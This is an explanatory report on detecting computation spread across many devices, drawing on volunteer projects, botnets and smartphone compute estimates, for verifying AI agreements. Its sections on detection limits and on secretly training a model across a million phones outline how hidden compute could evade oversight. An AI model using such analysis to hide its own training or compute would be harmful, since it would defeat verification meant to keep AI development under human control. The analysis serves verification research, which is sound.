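# Detecting Computation Spread Across Millions of Everyday Devices

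## What is dispersed computation, and what would it mean to detect it?

Dispersed computation means running one computing job on many devices in different places, none of which looks unusual by itself. The devices may be phones, home computers or office machines, and their owners may or may not know about the job. In volunteer computing, the owners choose to lend their devices to a project such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins. In a botnet, somebody controls the devices remotely without the owners' consent. Cryptojacking is using someone else's device to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

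AI policy has two related terms. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reserves "distributed" for training an AI model across several distant sites under one coordinator, and "decentralised" for training on machines that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Those terms are partly about control, whereas dispersion is only about location and visibility. A botnet with a single master can therefore be dispersed, but a job split between three large data centers is not, because each data center is easy to notice.

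### The same job in one building and on a million devices

LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, kept first place in the November 2026 ranking of supercomputers with a speed of 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Xinhua uses "exaflop" to mean 10^18 FLOP/s. People often write "flops" for both units, but FLOP measures an amount of work (like kilometres) and FLOP/s measures a speed (like kilometres per hour).

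Electricity also has separate units for rate and amount. The watt measures the rate of energy use, one joule per second. The kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household bill, is the amount of energy used by drawing 1,000 watts for one hour. TOP500, the organisation behind the ranking, puts LineShine's power draw at about 42.2 megawatts, or 42.2 million watts.

Suppose the same job ran on a million devices, each as efficient as LineShine.

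| | LineShine, one building | Each of a million devices |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 2.198 × 10^12 FLOP/s |
| Power | 42.2 megawatts | 42.2 watts |
| Work in a day | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP |
| Energy in a day | about 1 million kWh | about 1 kWh |

Each device now draws about as much power as an old incandescent bulb. This assumes equal efficiency for simplicity, but real devices would be more efficient at some tasks and less at others. A phone's neural processor, the part of its chip that runs AI models at low power, uses little energy for low-precision arithmetic but is unsuited to the high-precision arithmetic used for the TOP500 ranking. Even supercomputers differ a lot in efficiency. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026) cites figures from the November 2025 ranking showing that the American machine Aurora needs 38.69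 megawatts for 1.012 exaFLOP/s, while Germany's JUPITER needs 15.87 megawatts for 1.000. An observer who measured power perfectly but did not know the hardware could therefore misjudge the amount of computing by a factor of more than two.

When computation is dispersed across many devices, an observer loses the site signature, meaning the power draw, heat, buildings and cooling equipment that reveal a computing facility at one place. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data center with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses about as much power as a small city, and satellites can easily see the transmission lines that feed it.

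The signature fades well before the job is spread across home devices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tracks how it fades as the amount of hardware shrinks. The paper measures AI hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance, and assumes each one draws roughly a kilowatt.

A 10-megawatt facility, equivalent to 10,000 H100s, needs large cooling towers or chiller plants on a footprint of about 2,000 square metres. This is unusual for a building of that size, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt facility can use the air-cooled chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100-kilowatt facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Each of the million devices described above draws less than 50 watts, under a two-thousandth of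 the container's power.

Some signs of the computation remain after it is spread across many devices. The million devices together still draw 42.2 megawatts from the grid. They must exchange coordination traffic, the data they need to send and receive to work on a common job. Their owners may notice a fan running or a warm phone. Some jobs also leave public results. For example, anyone can estimate the hash rate of cryptocurrency miners, which is the number of guesses they make per second, from how often they succeed.

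### Where the electricity goes

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. According to the magazine Works in Progress, the mathematician John von Neumann found this puzzling because a computer seems to do no physical work in the usual sense. Unlike a crane, which stores energy in the load it lifts, a chip stores almost none. It switches a transistor by moving a little charge onto a wire and then letting it drain away, and resistance along the path turns the energy into heat. The result of the calculation is a pattern of charges or magnetised spots, which holds a negligible share of the energy used to produce it. The energy that the fan gives to the air also becomes heat as the air slows down.

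The exceptions are tiny. O'Reilly's *Cooling Your Data Center* mentions a few watts that leave a data center along its data lines. The heat is also lukewarm, so it blends easily into its surroundings. CERN's *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) puts it typically below 45 °C for electronics and data-processing equipment.

Dispersing a job spreads out its heat but does not reduce the total. Measuring that heat does not reveal any output that the electricity meter missed, because both measure the same energy.

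Home heating can cancel the signal. In a home with plain electric heaters on a thermostat, 42 watts from a computer let the heaters use 42 watts less, so the meter shows no change. In summer, the air conditioner has to pump the same heat outside, which adds perhaps a third to the computer's power draw.

### Noticing, locating and identifying

People use the word "detection" for three tasks. Noticing means establishing that hidden computation is happening somewhere. Locating means finding the devices involved. Identifying means learning what they compute. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the others, and they don't have to happen in that order.

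Electricity companies often notice unexplained electricity use but can't locate it. A company can compare the electricity it sends into a district with the total it bills customers there for. A gap may mean that someone, possibly a cryptocurrency miner, has bypassed a meter, but it doesn't show which building is responsible. Once the company has a suspect building, it may try load disaggregation, which uses the building's total electricity use to work out which appliances are running, but a steady load could still be a computer or a dehumidifier.

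Security researchers tend to start with one infected machine. An analyst who takes apart a malicious program on a laptop learns what it computes and that a botnet probably exists. But the analyst still needs to find out how many other machines are infected, and where they are, to clean them up and judge the damage.

The most recent interest comes from people who design checks on large-scale AI. States that agree to limit AI would want to know that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking the declared uses of AI chips from showing that there are no undeclared uses, whether in hidden data centers or in "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also treat finding the hardware and checking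 what known hardware does as separate goals. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than rely on discovering secret sites.

AI training can be identified from its power draw alone, at least close up. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a fast current probe around a graphics processor's power cables and told AI training apart from other work with 97% accuracy. Training alternates between calculating and communicating about once a second, and the power draw rises and falls with it. The paper adds that this rhythm is harder to pick out at the meter of a whole facility. Someone looking for a million unknown devices wouldn't know which cables to probe.

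### When a total shows what no single device does

Noticing that hidden computation exists is the task that a large number of devices might make easier. If N homes each contain one device that adds p watts, the hidden signal is Np watts. An observer compares the homes' total power consumption with a baseline, the level expected without hidden computation.

Each home strays from its expected level at random, because somebody boils a kettle or goes out for the evening. Call the typical size of that deviation σ. If the homes vary independently, highs in some offset lows in others. It is the squares of the deviations that add up, giving Nσ² for the total, so the total typically strays by only σ√N. The ratio of signal to random variation is

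Np / (σ√N) = (p/σ) × √N.

A hundred times as many homes make the signal ten times clearer. Averaging T independent readings shrinks the random part by a further factor of √T. The noise floor is the ordinary unexplained variation that remains after this adding and averaging, and a hidden signal must exceed it.

Baseline error, by contrast, is a lasting mistake in the expected level. For example, the observer might think that homes without hidden computation use 1,000 watts on average when they really use 1,010. If the mistake is a fraction b of the average home's load L, it adds up to bNL watts over N homes. The error grows in proportion to N, just as the signal does, and another year of readings doesn't reduce it.

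Real consumption data give sensible values to put in. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, used a year of hourly readings from over 180,000 customers of the Californian utility PG&E, whose homes averaged 1.05 kilowatts. They grouped customers at random, from one up to 100,000 at a time, and measured how far forecasts missed. For forecasts a day ahead their fitted curve was

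error (in %) = √(3562/W + 41.9),

where W is the group's average load in kilowatts. The first term is the random part, which fades as the group grows. For a home averaging 1 kilowatt it comes to about 600 watts.

The table below uses p = 42 watts, L = 1 kilowatt, σ = 600 watts and an assumed baseline error of 1%.

| Homes in the total | Homes with a device | Hidden load | Random variation in one hourly reading | Baseline error | Does the load show? |
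|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42 W | 600 W | 10 W | No |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 420 kW | 60 kW | 100 kW | Yes |
| 1 million | 1 million | 42 MW | 0.6 MW | 10 MW | Yes |
| 100 million | 1 million | 42 MW | 6 MW | 1,000 MW | No |

In a single home, the power used by appliances such as kettles hides the device. If 10,000 homes have one each, their total power use reveals the devices within an hour, even though every home still looks normal. The last two rows contain the same million devices doing the same job. They are easy to detect when concentrated in one city, but scattered over a large country they add 42 megawatts to a total whose expected value is uncertain by 1,000 megawatts. That uncertainty is the obstacle, not random variation, which is only 6 megawatts, a seventh of the signal. Averaging a hundred independent readings would cut the random variation to 0.6 megawatts but leave the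 uncertainty in the expected value unchanged.

Radio engineers faced this problem when they tried to detect faint transmitters in noise of uncertain strength. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, showed that below a certain signal-to-noise ratio, which they called the SNR wall, a detector cannot be reliable however long it runs. If the noise strength were known exactly, a detector could find any signal by running long enough. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) reports that pooling several receivers does not remove the wall.

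*BCI-Walls* (2022) uses the formula ρ − 1/ρ to calculate a detection threshold, or wall, for brain recordings in which the true noise may be up to ρ times higher or lower than assumed. The same reasoning applies to electricity, where a signal is beyond doubt only if the lowest plausible baseline with it exceeds the highest plausible baseline without it. If the baseline is uncertain by 1% either way, ρ is 1.01 and the wall is about 2% of the total. A device in every home adds 4.2%, which is above the wall, but a device in one of every hundred homes adds 0.042%, nearly fifty times too little.

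Even when the total shows the load, it does not show which homes carry it. The observer has to test each home separately to find them. An extra 42 watts reaches three times the random variation in a home's average only after about 1,800 independent hourly readings, or eleven weeks of them. Successive hours in one home are not independent, so the test would take longer. At that threshold, if the variation follows a bell curve, chance alone would also flag about 1,350 of every million homes without the load.

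The model makes detection look too easy in one respect, because it treats homes as varying independently. A cold evening raises demand in all of them together, and adding more homes does not average out a shared swing. This probably explains much of why Sevlian and Rajagopal's day-ahead error stopped falling at about 6.5%, with little gain beyond roughly 1,000 homes. The part of that error that comes from weather would average out over many days, unlike a true baseline error, but their curve cannot show how large each part is.

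Forecasts one hour ahead were much more accurate, with error floors between about 1.2% and 2.1% depending on the method. Sevlian and Rajagopal's methods predict the next hour largely from the hours and days before it, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of a baseline. If a million devices started at once, the forecast would be too low by their combined load for an hour or so. A lasting baseline error would not matter in that case, because it would affect the hours before and after the start equally. If the devices joined gradually over several months, their consumption would become part of the data used to make the forecast and would be counted as normal demand.

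## What have volunteer projects and botnets shown?

Ordinary devices have shared large computing jobs since the late 1990s. A few of these jobs ran on about a million devices, like the hypothetical case in the table above, and probably used about as much power.

### SETI@home

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home on 17 May 1999 (*Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts*, 2011) to search for radio signals from other civilisations. It ran until 2020. Most of the data came from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, where the team recorded whatever part of the sky other astronomers were observing.

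*SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the recordings reached people's homes. A server split the recorded frequency band into 256 narrow strips and cut each strip into pieces 107 seconds long. Each piece was a work unit, a file that one computer could analyse on its own. The volunteer's program, called the client, downloaded a work unit, searched it for unusual signals and sent back what it found. The signal from a transmitter on a moving planet drifts in frequency, so the client repeated the search for 123,000 possible drift rates.

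Each work unit was a small file that required a lot of computation. Based on the sample format, it held about half a megabyte, and the main processor of a typical Windows machine took over two hours to analyse it. That averages about 64 bytes per second, or some 600 words of plain text a minute. The traffic was conspicuous only at Berkeley, where sending out work units filled the research center's 100-megabit connection and the team had to rent a faster one.

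Some results came back wrong because computers overheated, programs had bugs, or, in a few cases, volunteers faked results to get credit for work they hadn't done. The server sent each work unit to two computers and accepted the results only if they matched, for example to within 0.1 Hz on frequency and 1% on power. If they didn't match, the server sent the work unit to a third computer. Running everything twice halved the useful computing power, so the team later let computers with a good record skip most of the checks, which cut the loss to a few percent.

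The SETI@home team had planned for 50,000 volunteers. According to EarthSky's *SETI@home takes a closer look at 100 notable signals* (2026), 200,000 people downloaded the software within days, and the project had 2 million users a year later. Korpela and colleagues put the peak at about a million active participants. Between 2006 and 2020 the number of active computers fell from 350,000 to 140,000, but their combined speed rose from 100 to 600 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s), largely because of graphics processors. In total the project used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which LineShine could do in little more than three days.

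These figures are hard to reconcile. The total averages about 900 teraFLOP/s over 21 years, which is more than the speed in either 2006 or 2020. The 2011 status report gives 3,500 teraFLOP/s. Perhaps the speed peaked between 2006 and 2020, but it looks as if even the people handing out the work knew their total computing power only to within a factor of a few.

The volunteers' computers produced 12 billion detections. In a companion paper, also cited as *SETI@home*, Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025) explain how software discarded interference and grouped the remaining detections into about 20 million candidates. Experts looked at roughly the top thousand and picked 92 to observe again. Arecibo had collapsed in December 2020, so the team used FAST, a larger telescope in China, and had observed 80 of the 92 when the paper appeared. According to Howell (2026), in *China’s Telescope is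 Double-Checking Old SETI@Home Signals*, Korpela had still not heard from his Chinese colleagues in May 2026 and assumed they had nothing significant to report.

### BOINC

Volunteers running SETI@home's first client had to install a new version whenever the analysis changed. In 2005 the project moved to BOINC, a general platform for volunteer computing that a Berkeley team had been developing since 2002. Any research group can set up a BOINC server. Volunteers install a single client, choose which projects to support, and receive updates automatically. The client starts every exchange with the server and uses ordinary web traffic, so it works behind most firewalls.

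*BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) counted about 30 volunteer projects at the end of 2018, most of them on the BOINC platform. Together they had 700,000 active devices and an average speed of 93 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s). Several are still running, including Einstein@home, which looks for pulsars. In February 2026, World Community Grid, which hosts mainly medical research, listed totals since its launch of 7.7 million devices and 2.7 million years of computing time. That is about four months per device, so the number working at any one time must have been far below 7.7 million.

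Anderson writes that BOINC is "designed to compute invisibly to the volunteer". It yields the processor to any other program that needs it and limits its own memory use. On a phone, it computes only when the battery is full and the charger is connected, and it communicates only over Wi-Fi. Owners who worry about heat can make it pause at regular intervals. These limits are for the owner's comfort rather than to hide the client, which the owner installed and can open at any time. But a hidden program could follow the same limits, and if it ran only at night while the phone was charging, the owner would have few chances to notice.

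### Folding@home in 2020

Folding@home, which began in 2000, had about 30,000 active devices before the pandemic. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the project turned to the coronavirus, new volunteers took it past a million devices in less than three months. The organisers briefly struggled to find enough servers to supply all the computers with work.

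*Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduced the project's figures for 25 March: 4.63 million processor cores (the separate calculating units inside main processors), about 430,000 graphics processors and a speed of 1.5 exaFLOP/s. This speed is "x86-equivalent", which means that a graphics processor's work is counted as the number of operations an ordinary PC processor would need to do it. Counting the graphics processors' own operations instead gave a total of 0.77 exaFLOP/s. By 12 April the x86-equivalent speed had reached 2.43 exaFLOP/s.

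Those numbers include every machine that had returned work within the previous 50 days. A computer that finished one work unit on 5 February and returned nothing after that still counted as "active" on 25 March. Zimmerman and colleagues used a three-day window. They counted about 280,000 graphics processors and 4.8 million cores at the peak, and estimated 1.01 exaFLOP/s, less than half the 2.43 on the website. Both estimates use nearly the same speed per device, so the difference comes mainly from the choice of window. The assumed speed is conservative, at a third of what one graphics card from 2014 could do.

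The Folding@home team could not look up how many machines were running. A client contacts the server when it starts a work unit and when it finishes, and may be silent in between for anywhere from tens of minutes to a few days. Volunteers can also switch their machines off at any time. An outside observer trying to measure a hidden job of this kind would have less information than the team, whose own estimate was uncertain by a factor of two.

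Most of the newcomers later left. At the end of October 2025, the project ran at 24.8 x86-equivalent petaFLOP/s, about 1% of its peak speed.

### How much power did Folding@home draw?

The device counts allow a rough estimate of power use. On 25 March 2020 the project listed 435,563 graphics processors and 593,983 main processors. The wattages in the table are assumptions based on the gaming cards and desktop processors of the time. They cover only the power drawn at the wall socket beyond what an idle computer draws. The middle case assumes that 60% of the machines are running at any moment, a figure Anderson cites for how often volunteers' desktop computers are available.

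| | Extra power per graphics processor | Extra power per main processor | Share running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 W | 40 W | 40% | 27 MW |
| Middle | 150 W | 60 W | 60% | 61 MW |
| High | 250 W | 100 W | 100% | 168 MW |

In one building, 61 megawatts would be hard to miss. It is six times the load of Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt facility.

The world used roughly 25,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), an average of about 2.85 million megawatts. The middle estimate is 0.002% of that. A deliberately extreme estimate starts from the high case, assumes that every volunteer left a computer on just for the project (another 60 watts each), and scales the result up to the April peak. It comes to about 320 megawatts, or 0.011% of world use, which is still 180 times smaller than the 2% wall calculated earlier. Lockdowns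 were also changing electricity demand in many countries that month, which made any baseline less reliable than usual.

The extra power use could be noticeable inside volunteers' homes. A gaming PC with both processors at work would have drawn about 210 extra watts in the middle case, five times as much as each of the hypothetical devices in the LineShine comparison. Merritt's *Virus War Goes Viral* quotes a volunteer in Britain who joked that Folding@home had "on and off heated the top floor of my house", though he already knew the cause.

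It is less clear whether spreading out the job wasted energy. Anderson notes that data centers do more computing per watt than many home devices, but they also use electricity for cooling, which homes generally do not.

### ZeroAccess

The ZeroAccess botnet infected Windows PCs and made money from them by faking clicks on advertisements and mining bitcoins. The security company Symantec estimated in 2013 that the botnet included 1.9 million machines.

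To measure how much extra electricity the mining used, Symantec's engineers infected some old office computers and connected them to power meters. A computer drew 136 watts while mining and 60 watts while idle, a difference of 1.82 kilowatt-hours a day. For 1.9 million machines, Symantec calculated a total of 3,458 megawatt-hours a day.

Spread over 24 hours, 3,458 megawatt-hours is an average of 144 megawatts, about 6% of the 2,484 megawatts that California's largest power station could produce. Symantec called the total considerably more than the station's output, but that comparison confuses an amount of energy with a rate. The 144 megawatts is more than three times LineShine's power draw, but only about 0.005% of the world average used above for Folding@home.

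The 144 megawatts is also hypothetical. Symantec assumed that every infected machine mined all day and matched the test computers, and it called its calculation a rough approximation. ZeroAccess had stopped mining by the time Symantec published the figure. A Symantec researcher told CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, that the botnet's operators had removed the mining program in April 2013. The number of machines that had mined before then is uncertain. Danny Huang and colleagues at UC San Diego traced ZeroAccess mining to at least 2,600 computers in the United States, but that is only a minimum.

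The botnet was poor at mining bitcoins. At the speed Symantec measured, all 1.9 million machines together would have made 2.85 trillion guesses per second, according to CoinDesk (2013). The whole Bitcoin network was then making over a thousand trillion, so the botnet would have contributed less than 0.3% of the network's hash rate. The machines would have used $560,887 worth of electricity a day to earn $2,165 in bitcoins, which made sense only because the victims paid for the electricity.

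Symantec first saw ZeroAccess in the summer of 2011. Security programs recognised it on infected machines, and in April 2013 another company, Fortinet, saw 100,000 new infections a day, according to Information Age's *Symantec takes a bite out of bitcoin-mining botnet ZeroAccess*. Infected computers passed instructions to one another instead of relying on a central server, so defenders had nothing obvious to shut down. Symantec found a weakness in this system and used it to divert the botnet's messages to machines that Symantec controlled, a technique called sinkholing. The operation began on 16 July 2013 and took more than half a million computers away from the botnet's operators.

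Energy played no part in the discovery, because Symantec measured power use only after it had the program in its laboratory. ZeroAccess's other activity, generating fake clicks, was more conspicuous on the network. An infected test machine doing this produced about 257 megabytes of traffic an hour, roughly a thousand times the rate at which SETI@home sent work to a typical processor.

### Smominru

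The Smominru botnet spread through a flaw in Windows and mined Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors could still mine with some success after Bitcoin mining had moved to specialised hardware. The security company Proofpoint began tracking the botnet in May 2017.

Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* describes two independent ways of judging the size of the Smominru botnet. The infected machines mined through a pool, a service that combines the work of many miners and shares out the earnings. The pool showed the hash rate behind the operators' payment address, and from this Proofpoint judged Smominru to be about twice the size of Adylkuzz, an earlier mining botnet. Proofpoint then worked with two anti-abuse organisations on a sinkholing operation, which found more than 526,000 infected Windows machines. The largest numbers were in Russia, India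 and Taiwan.

The operators earned about $8,500 a day, or less than two cents per machine. When Proofpoint asked the pool to block their payment address, the operators switched to a new one and recovered two thirds of their previous hash rate.

Here too, electricity came up only as a cost to the victims. Proofpoint believed most of the machines were servers, so Smominru is weaker evidence about phones and home PCs than its size suggests. Servers often run day and night in rooms with their own cooling, where extra load may attract less attention than in a bedroom.

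Newer botnets such as Aisuru and Kimwolf, which flood websites with traffic, were also discovered through their network activity. None of these cases proves that electricity data could not have revealed a botnet, because the companies hunting botnets were not looking at it. They didn't need to, since they could learn far more from a copy of the malicious program.

### Secrecy and divisible work

Folding@home and ZeroAccess show that a job can run on around a million machines without a building that would reveal it. Hiding such a job is harder than spreading it out, partly because volunteer projects rely on publicity to find machines. SETI@home's numbers surged during a year of worldwide media coverage and declined afterwards, and Folding@home grew because of a widely discussed pandemic. A secret project cannot advertise, so its organisers must either slip the work into software that people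 install for some other reason or break into the machines, and security companies constantly search for break-ins. But discovery did not quickly end ZeroAccess, which had 1.9 million machines two years after Symantec first saw it.

The work also has to split into independent pieces. A radio recording can be split this way, and so can cryptocurrency mining, where one machine's guesses don't depend on another's. Anderson considers volunteer computing less suitable for jobs that need very large memory or a lot of communication for each calculation. Training an AI model over the internet is difficult because the devices have to keep communicating their changes to a shared model.

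Even the volunteer projects did some of their computing in one place. SETI@home's clients could search each work unit separately, but finding signals that recurred over 14 years meant comparing billions of detections with one another. The team did this on a large-memory computing cluster at a Max Planck institute in Hanover.

Folding@home's work on the coronavirus's spike protein was divided similarly. Zimmerman and colleagues ran 22 rounds of 22 short simulations on Microsoft's commercial cloud service, using the results of each round to choose the starting points for the next. They then sent a varied set of starting structures to the volunteers. Each round of such a process has to wait for its slowest machine, and a single work unit on Folding@home could take days.

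## How much computing power do consumer devices hold?

The standard way to estimate the world's computing power is to multiply the number of devices of each type by the speed of a typical one, then add the results. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López did this in *Science* in 2011 for everything from pocket calculators to supercomputers. They estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown by 58% a year since 1986. An instruction is any single step of a program, so their total doesn't convert directly into FLOP/s.

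### Five years of smartphones

In *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to smartphones. They wanted to show that ordinary devices could help train large AI models. For each brand, they multiplied the number of phones shipped in a year by the peak speed of the brand's chips. The last column below shows their total for each year divided by the number of phones shipped that year.

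| Year | Phones shipped (millions) | Combined peak speed (exaFLOP/s) | Average per phone (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,265 | 817 | 0.65 |
| 2021 | 1,350 | 1,637 | 1.21 |
| 2022 | 1,193 | 1,788 | 1.50 |
| 2023 | 1,142 | 2,278 | 1.99 |
| 2024 | 1,223 | 2,758 | 2.26 |
| All five years | 6,173 | 9,278 | 1.50 |

The paper's text gives a much lower 2024 average of 1.38 teraFLOP/s. At that average, 2,758 exaFLOP/s would require 2 billion phones, but only 1.2 billion were shipped.

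The discrepancy arises because Shen and colleagues calculate the total from the midpoint of each brand's range of chip speeds, not from the 1.38 average, whose origin the paper doesn't explain. Apple's range for 2024 is 1.91 to 2.29 teraFLOP/s, so its 225.9 million phones, at 2.10 teraFLOP/s each, add 474 exaFLOP/s. Xiaomi's range is 3.38 to 4.95 teraFLOP/s, so its 168.6 million phones add 703 exaFLOP/s.

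Those midpoints are probably too high. The bottom of Samsung's range rises from 0.49 teraFLOP/s in 2022 to 3.38 in 2024, which would mean its slowest phone became seven times faster in two years. Samsung, Xiaomi and OPPO sell many cheap phones, but their 2024 ranges seem to include only fast chips. These three brands shipped 40% of the phones in the 2024 count and account for 69% of its computing power. If their phones averaged 1.7 teraFLOP/s instead of 3.8, the overall average would match the 1.38 given in the text, and the year's total would fall to about 1,700 exaFLOP/s.

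The five-year sum also depends on every phone still working. Leaving out the phones from 2020 and 2021 removes 42% of the devices but only 26% of the computing power, because older phones are slower. Together, the two corrections could halve the estimate of 9,278 exaFLOP/s. Shen and colleagues call their estimate a reliable lower bound, but it looks more like an upper bound for phones from those five years.

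Other consumer devices would add to the total. For PCs, the paper gives only growth rates in peak speed, which has risen by about 20% a year for laptops and 29% for desktops. Gaming hardware probably adds more per device. A mid-range graphics card or a current console peaks at roughly 10 teraFLOP/s, so every 100 million of them would add about 1,000 exaFLOP/s, as much as 440 million of the 2024 phones. Gaming PCs and consoles also have mains power and fans.

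### Phones against AI chips

Most AI computing happens on specialised chips in data centers. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, put the world's stock of these chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) later estimated that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were already running, since new chips take months to install.

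Whether phones or AI chips have more computing power depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A computer can store a decimal number in 32 bits (binary digits), or less precisely in 16 or 8. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs fewer transistors, so a chip of a given size can do more of it per second. AI models work well despite the rounding, and chip designers have taken advantage of this.

Shen and colleagues put an H100's peak at 59.3 teraFLOP/s at 32-bit precision. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) lists about 4,000 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, but that figure appears to rely on a shortcut that skips calculations involving zeros. Without the shortcut, the chip reaches about 2,000 teraFLOP/s, about 34 times its 32-bit speed.

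| | 32-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) | 8-bit peak (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped 2020–2024 | 9,278 | unknown |
| 15.7 million H100-equivalents | 931 | 31,000 |
| 20 million H100-equivalents | 1,186 | 40,000 |

At 32-bit precision, the phones have ten times the computing power of the AI chips using the smaller count of chips, and eight times using the larger count. If the AI chips switch to 8-bit numbers while the phones' total stays at 9,278, the AI chips have three or four times the computing power of the phones.

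The second comparison understates the phones' computing power, because they can also work faster at low precision. To match 20 million H100-equivalents, the 6.2 billion phones would need an average 8-bit speed of 6.5 trillion operations per second. Manufacturers advertise several times that speed for the neural processors in their flagship phones, but many cheap phones have no such processor. Which group has more 8-bit computing power therefore depends on how many of the phones have one, and that number can't be determined from these sources.

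The 32-bit column probably overstates the AI chips' computing power because it multiplies the number of H100-equivalents by 59.3 teraFLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, and newer chips have improved mainly at low precision. In Shiller's figures, Nvidia's later B200 does more than twice as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100 but only two-thirds as many 64-bit ones.

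AI chips are catching up. Their total computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continued throughout 2026, the total would reach a little over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. At the 32-bit rate used above, that is about 3,100 exaFLOP/s, a third of the five-year phone total.

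Peak speed is an imperfect measure even within one class of hardware. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that AI chips' capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while their peak 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. Chips also need to move data in and out of memory and between one another, which FLOP/s doesn't measure.

### From peak speed to usable speed

Shen and colleagues calculate that about 60,700 phones at 2 teraFLOP/s each could match the 2,048 graphics processors that trained DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese AI model, if the phones worked "ideally" in parallel. Their estimate uses the 32-bit speed of an H100 graphics processor, but DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Matching the 8-bit speed would take about 2 million such phones, or fewer if they also used faster low-precision hardware.

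Communication between devices is a greater obstacle. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and no phone could hold a full copy. Epoch AI estimates that training such a model would take 5,000 years if each device kept a full copy and exchanged updates over a typical home connection after every training step.

To see how the limits combine in a smaller job, suppose somebody secretly trains a model with 200 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on a million average phones from 2024. The phones' combined theoretical peak is 2.26 exaFLOP/s, close to LineShine's 2.198, but LineShine reached its speed in a real test with much more precise arithmetic.

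The hidden program follows BOINC's rules for phones. If those rules let it run for six hours a day on each phone, an average of 25% of the phones are available at any given time.

**Memory.** Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter itself, its latest correction and two running averages. This model therefore needs 3.2 gigabytes, plus working space. This estimate assumes that half of the phones can spare that much. Splitting a model between devices reduces the memory each one needs, but the devices then have to pass intermediate results to one another during every step. The company Pluralis Research trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on volunteers' machines.

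Phones have no fan and slow down when they get hot. We assume they sustain half their peak speed for hours at a time.

**Connection speed.** Devices can communicate less by training separate copies of the model for a while and then merging them. When the company Prime Intellect trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, the machines computed for about 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for 7, so they computed 84% of the time. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, the phones could exchange updates for the small model in under four minutes, so 84% is a reasonable estimate for them too.

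Merging also wastes some of the work, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one copy to eight was as harmful as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase costs the same again, a job with N copies needs

1.5^(log₈ N)

times as many operations as ordinary training. For 10,000 copies that is about 6 times, the figure Epoch AI gives. In this example about 125,000 phones are available and have enough memory at any moment, and the formula gives roughly 10. This is a long extrapolation from eight copies, and better training methods might reduce the loss.

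| Limit | Share that remains | Speed left (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of a million phones | | 2,260 |
| Availability | 25% | 565 |
| Memory | 50% | 283 |
| Heat | 50% | 141 |
| Connection: time spent exchanging updates | 84% | 119 |
| Connection: work lost in merging | 10% | 12 |

The job gets about 0.5% of the phones' peak speed. The first three shares are guesses, and halving each of them would cut the result to one-eighth. Imperfect software would reduce it further, as it does in data centers, where Epoch AI assumes training achieves about 30% of peak.

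For training at 32-bit precision, these losses reverse the ranking. Even if every phone shipped from 2020 to 2024 took part, at 0.5% of peak they would deliver about 50 exaFLOP/s, and merging so many copies would reduce that further. At 30% of peak, 20 million H100-equivalents would deliver about 360 exaFLOP/s.

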